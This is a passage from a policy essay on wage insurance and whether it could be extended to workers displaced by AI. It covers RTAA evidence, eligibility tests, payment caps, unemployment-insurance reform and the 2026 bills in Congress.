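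Two other schemes fit this explanation. Germany offered workers aged 50 or over half the gap in the first year and 30% in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job, and few took part. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, for people on welfare, paid half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark, and gave them a year to find full-time work. It raised employment and earnings by about as much as RTAA did and also paid for itself. The payment didn't depend on what a person had earned before, so it wasn't strictly wage insurance, but the results suggest that people respond to this kind of offer when they have time to use it.

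### Objections

Critics worry that wage insurance pushes people into worse jobs, and theory does predict that people will settle for less. Hyman and his co-authors found no sign of this. Eligible workers earned $338 more than ineligible ones in their first full quarter back at work, a difference well within the margin of error. They were no more likely to move from employer to employer, and they went to firms of similar age and size. This is probably because they accepted lower offers than they otherwise would have, but returned to work before offers in general got worse.

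This evidence is good but not conclusive. The margin of error on starting pay is wide enough to include a fall of about 11%. The estimate for type of employer, measured by the usual pay at firms of the same industry, age and size, is more precise and rules out a decline of more than 3%. Payroll records don't show whether the work was duller or used less of a person's skill. About 63% of the workers just under 50 who found new jobs had changed industry within three years, and wage insurance made no difference to that share, although supporters had hoped it would increase it. Younger workers, who have more years to benefit from a new trade, might respond differently.

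Another objection is that employers could keep part of the money by offering lower wages. Suppose a firm that would have paid the worker in the example $35,000 offers $33,000 instead. The insurance payment rises from $5,000 to $6,000, so the worker loses only half of the $2,000 cut and the government covers the rest. Employers could hardly do this under RTAA, because fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, employers generally didn't know who they were, and the state paid the workers directly.

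None of that would stop employers from lowering their offers under a much larger programme. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, acknowledges that they might, which would reduce the benefit to workers. A firm that advertises one wage for everybody would risk losing uninsured applicants by cutting that wage, so employers probably couldn't capture the whole benefit. Insured workers might also get some jobs ahead of other applicants, in which case total employment would rise by less than the study implies. RTAA is too small to show how large either effect would be.

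Wage insurance pays many people who would have taken the same job anyway. About 80% of the workers just too young for RTAA found work within four years, and eligibility did not noticeably raise that share, though it did get people back to work sooner. The study's budget estimate already allows for this waste because it counts every payment.

Wage insurance also pays only some of the people who find jobs. Among workers under 50 who found one, 32% earned more than before or more than the programme's limit, so they would have received nothing even if they had been old enough. A reemployment bonus, by contrast, pays a fixed sum to anyone who finds work quickly. And if the aim is to insure people against a loss, paying someone who would have taken the $35,000 job anyway is not a waste.

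On that view, a bigger problem is that wage insurance pays nothing to people who never find a job. About a fifth of the workers just under 50 found no job in four years.

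## Extending wage insurance to AI, and what other economists say

Congress could revive RTAA and open it to workers displaced by AI with a fairly short bill. Deciding whom to count as displaced by AI and how much of a high salary to insure would be harder. Wage insurance also would not obviously help people who never got a first job, or anyone if there are too few jobs to move into. Economists disagree about each of these problems, but they are not responding to Branstetter, who called only in general terms for a stronger safety net.

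### Who would qualify

The proposal closest to an AI version of TAA comes from Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist at the University of Pennsylvania who also sits on an economic advisory board at the AI company Anthropic. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) outlines AI Adjustment Insurance, a programme that would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance.

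Someone would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Marinescu suggested a rough test when the economists Fradkin and Benzell interviewed her for *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. Officials could plausibly attribute a layoff to AI if the worker's occupation was highly exposed to AI and the employer had recently invested in it. She accepted that officials would make mistakes in both directions, and said she hadn't fully thought the process through.

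Her test would be quicker than a TAA investigation, and the customer service agent whose employer bought an AI system would pass it easily. But if the same employer also laid off its bookkeepers that month because it had lost a big client, they would probably qualify too, since bookkeeping is exposed to AI and the firm had just bought an AI system. A copywriter whose agency closed because its clients now write their own copy with AI would fail the test, because the agency itself had not bought any AI.

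Employers' own explanations may not help much, because a firm in trouble may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Benzell mentioned that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had blamed AI for layoffs, though a cynic might have blamed its falling share price.

Marinescu argues for a special programme on the grounds that society has chosen to let AI spread without much control, as it chose free trade, and so owes something to the people who get hurt. Benzell objected that AI would spread if the government did nothing, so banning it would be the policy choice. Marinescu replied that the status quo isn't necessarily the right point of comparison. Even if she is right, James's fairness objection to TAA applies here too.

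An economist who has studied AI's effect on jobs goes further, arguing against AI-specific schemes in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." The economist's example is radiology. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to a group that turned out not to need it.

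The example is a strong objection to retraining subsidies for a chosen occupation. It is a weaker objection to wage insurance, because radiologists who kept their jobs would have received nothing.

Wage insurance may not need a test of why a worker lost a job. A state agency could use payroll records to check that the person had lost a job and now earned less. RTAA cost about $14 million a year. If James's ratio of 30 other displaced workers for each one displaced by trade still holds, a version for all displaced workers aged 50 or over would cost about $440 million a year under the same rules and with the same low take-up. The cost would be higher because a better-known programme would attract more claims, but even several times that amount would be small for a federal programme.

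Some supporters of wage insurance would keep the test. In its *AI Disruption Plan*, the centrist think tank Third Way recommends a federal scheme only for people over a certain age who have to take lower-paid work because of AI. This would limit the cost but lead to the same arguments over bookkeepers and copywriters.

### How much of a high salary to insure

Suppose AI replaces a 56-year-old office manager who earned $110,000 a year, and she finds a new job at $80,000. She is old enough for RTAA but would get nothing from it, because her new salary is above the $50,000 limit. She would earn $60,000 less over two years than she would have in her old job. The table shows what she would receive if Congress lifted the limits and kept the replacement share at one half.

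| Rules | Total payment over two years | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| RTAA's limits | $0 | 0% |
| No earnings limit, $10,000 cap | $10,000 | 17% |
| No earnings limit and no cap | $30,000 | 50% |

The cap would end her payments of $1,250 a month after eight months. Without it, they would continue for the full two years and bring her income to $95,000 a year.

RTAA seems to have paid for itself, but an uncapped scheme might not. Hyman, Kovak and Leive put the cost at about $2,970 per eligible worker, based on payments of roughly $5,600 per recipient. With payments of $30,000, the cost would be about $15,900, well above the $10,818 the government gained. The government would collect more tax from someone earning $80,000, which might close much of the gap. But it would save little more in unemployment benefits, because states cap the weekly payment.

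Dropping the earnings limit but keeping a cap on payments looks like the safer choice. By the same method, payments of $10,000 each would cost about $5,300 per eligible worker, so the scheme could still cover its costs if well-paid workers responded as strongly as RTAA's recipients did. Nobody knows whether they would. A $10,000 payment is a smaller share of an $80,000 salary, and people who earned $110,000 may have savings that let them keep looking for work longer.

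Without a cap, the office manager would get three times as much public money as the worker whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000, even though she would still earn far more. But her mortgage is probably based on her old salary, and insurance normally pays more to people who lose more. Marinescu wants the coverage to be partial in any case. Fradkin had pointed out that full insurance would be expensive and would give people little reason to prepare for AI.

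Wage insurance would also not cover another large cost, the loss of employer health insurance. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, and those who lose their jobs can keep their plan for a while only if they pay the employer's share as well as their own. In a newspaper column, the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) says she considers this the biggest obstacle to any long-term programme for the unemployed. If the office manager's new employer offers no health plan, her real loss is well over $30,000 a year.

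### Young people who were never hired

The clearest employment gap linked to AI so far is among people in their early twenties, and wage insurance is poorly suited to them. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Some of these young people lost their jobs. If Congress removed the age limit, a 24-year-old programmer whose pay fell from $70,000 to $50,000 would get $10,000 a year at a replacement share of one half. But a graduate who hoped for a $70,000 programming job and is working in a shop for $35,000 would get nothing, because the formula uses previous pay and the graduate never earned the higher wage. If firms are shrinking mainly by hiring fewer beginners, a large part of the harm will be to people who never got the better-paid job.

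The economist writing in The Argument doubts that advanced AI caused the early declines that researchers at Stanford and Harvard found among young workers. The declines began right after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when companies still had little idea how to use it, so the wider economy may have been responsible. This is a fair point about the first months, but it doesn't explain why there was still a gap in 2026, after many companies had worked out how to use AI. And a graduate who can't find work needs help whatever the cause, which is another reason to avoid a test based on AI.

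Some historical evidence suggests that older workers will need wage insurance more than younger ones. The same essay cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of telephone exchanges. The operators who were in the job when the machines arrived suffered, while later generations of young people went into other occupations and did fine. The essay uses this to show that technological change can be painful without causing mass unemployment. Those operators are also almost exactly the kind of workers wage insurance is meant for.

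For young people who were never hired, a flat payment or a job would be more useful. A 2023 bill described by the Senate Finance Committee (2023) would have paid a jobseeker allowance of $250 a week to unemployed people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, including those entering the labour force for the first time. Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, made a similar suggestion in a statement supporting Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). He wrote that more national service jobs could give entry-level workers squeezed out by AI some experience and managerial skills. Such jobs might help more than cash, since they would provide the experience these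 young people are failing to get.

### When there are too few jobs

Wage insurance can make a worker more willing to accept a job, but it helps only if jobs are available. If 100 displaced workers are competing for 60 jobs, insuring all of them will mostly affect which workers are hired.

One of the podcast's hosts put this objection to Marinescu. She agreed that displaced workers would increase competition wherever they went, and compared this to help for jobseekers, which research has found stops working when too many people in one local market get it. But she argued that wage insurance makes people consider a wider range of jobs, so they don't all compete for the same ones.

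Marinescu also thinks it is a mistake to assume the number of jobs is fixed. If AI makes production cheaper, it can make other work more productive and create new jobs, though perhaps only after several rounds of disruption. She doesn't think a massive net loss of jobs is the most likely outcome.

Losing several jobs to AI would still be hard on insured workers. Marinescu noted that a person who lost a second job could claim again, but under RTAA's formula, each payment is based only on the latest fall in pay. If the office manager later dropped from $80,000 to $60,000, the new payment would cover half of that $20,000, although she would be earning $50,000 less than when she started.

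Wages could also fall more generally. Marinescu and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording have built a model that divides the economy into intelligence work and physical work. In the model, wages can start to fall once AI has automated about a third of the intelligence tasks. A payment that stops after two years is designed for people who can work their way back to higher pay, so it would not suit an economy in which pay was falling generally.

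For lasting mass unemployment, Marinescu proposes a second programme, the Digital Dividend, which would give everyone a small, unconditional cash payment funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became permanently scarce. She leans towards a sales tax on all digital goods and services, because a tax on AI alone would be easier to avoid. Unconditional payments matter in this scenario because much American aid, including food stamps for most adults without disabilities, depends on working or looking for work.

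Paying $100 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost around $400 billion a year, hundreds of times the estimate above for covering all displaced workers over 50 under RTAA's rules. Each person would still get only $1,200 a year, which nobody could live on. Marinescu argues for starting small so that the payment system would already exist if the country needed larger payments.

Representative Greg Casar would respond to mass unemployment with jobs instead of cash. His bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported that the money would pay for housing and infrastructure construction, child care, and elder care.

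Some critics think any of this would do harm. Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator and trained economist, argued in a Wall Street Journal commentary, *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Their warning applies much more to long unemployment benefits and guaranteed incomes than to wage insurance, which pays nothing to people who stay out of work. Marinescu thinks even generous benefits do little harm when unemployment is very high, because jobs are so scarce that if some people search less hard, others fill the vacancies just as quickly.

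### Repairing unemployment insurance first

Many economists would rather start with unemployment insurance (UI). The Argument contends that nobody knows whom AI will displace, and that UI already exists in every state and responds to any kind of shock. UI also needs repair, because claims overwhelmed it during the COVID-19 pandemic and many unemployed people still don't qualify or can't easily get their benefits.

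In October 2026 the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute set out a similar position in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*. It recommends higher benefits that last longer, broader and more uniform eligibility, and better data systems. An employer's UI taxes usually rise when its former workers claim benefits, which gives it a reason to contest their claims. The institute wants to align employers' incentives with workers' access to benefits. It also warns that a separate programme for AI would face disputes over eligibility and might struggle to win renewal in Congress, both of which were problems for TAA.

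In 2024 Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, likewise advised building on known policies. Those could include wage insurance, which the United States has run for about two decades. He gave this advice before the 2026 bills on AI and jobs.

Others want to do more than repair UI. Monroe argued in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (2026) that sweeping job losses would need other policies as well. Robert Litan, who has been proposing wage insurance since the 1980s, has a new scheme with its own cost estimates, which he presents in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) as a novel way to protect workers from disruption by AI.

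In November 2026 Equitable Growth, the think tank that published Leibenluft's brief, released a long paper on the subject. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* accepts that the speed and size of the job losses are uncertain but argues against delay. Marinescu agrees, because passing a law takes so long that help might come too late. The UI-first economists are right that uncertainty is a good reason to choose flexible policies, but it doesn't justify waiting.

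Better unemployment benefits could make wage insurance more useful. The 2023 bill would have required states to replace 75% of a worker's lost wages. The machinist who used to earn $1,000 a week would then receive $750 while unemployed, and would lose $50 a week by taking the $700 job. With $150 of wage insurance, he would gain $100. Marinescu combines the two policies partly because the longer benefits might discourage some people from looking for work, and wage insurance rewards them for finding it.

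Economists who want to fix unemployment insurance (UI) first could reply that wage insurance can wait until UI works. Waiting makes sense for state administrators, who would probably have to run both programs. But even a perfect UI system would not compensate workers whose new jobs pay less than their old ones.

### Bills in Congress in 2026

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, nearly 80% of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. Many of the recent bills focus on training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

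Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, released a broader proposal on 23 October. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more types of workers and create an allowance for jobseekers outside the unemployment system, including gig workers. A companion bill would tax data centres to help pay for support.

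Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. U.S. unemployment normally gets that high only in severe recessions. AI could eliminate most of the jobs in several occupations without raising the overall rate anywhere near 8.5%.

Wyden's bill also contains a programme called Transition Wages, which would give people displaced by AI income support while they retrain. Despite its name, it is not wage insurance. Blake said the support would last up to 26 extra weeks, but also cited a Roll Call report that put it at up to two years. Twenty-six weeks is too short for most courses that lead to a new profession. The table of contents of the draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) lists no section on wage insurance. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass because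 Democrats did not control the Senate.

The bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September would create a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Sperling's summary of what it would support lists new careers, new businesses, national service jobs and better unemployment benefits, but not wage insurance.

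The March 2026 bill to revive TAA would bring back wage insurance, but only for workers displaced by trade.
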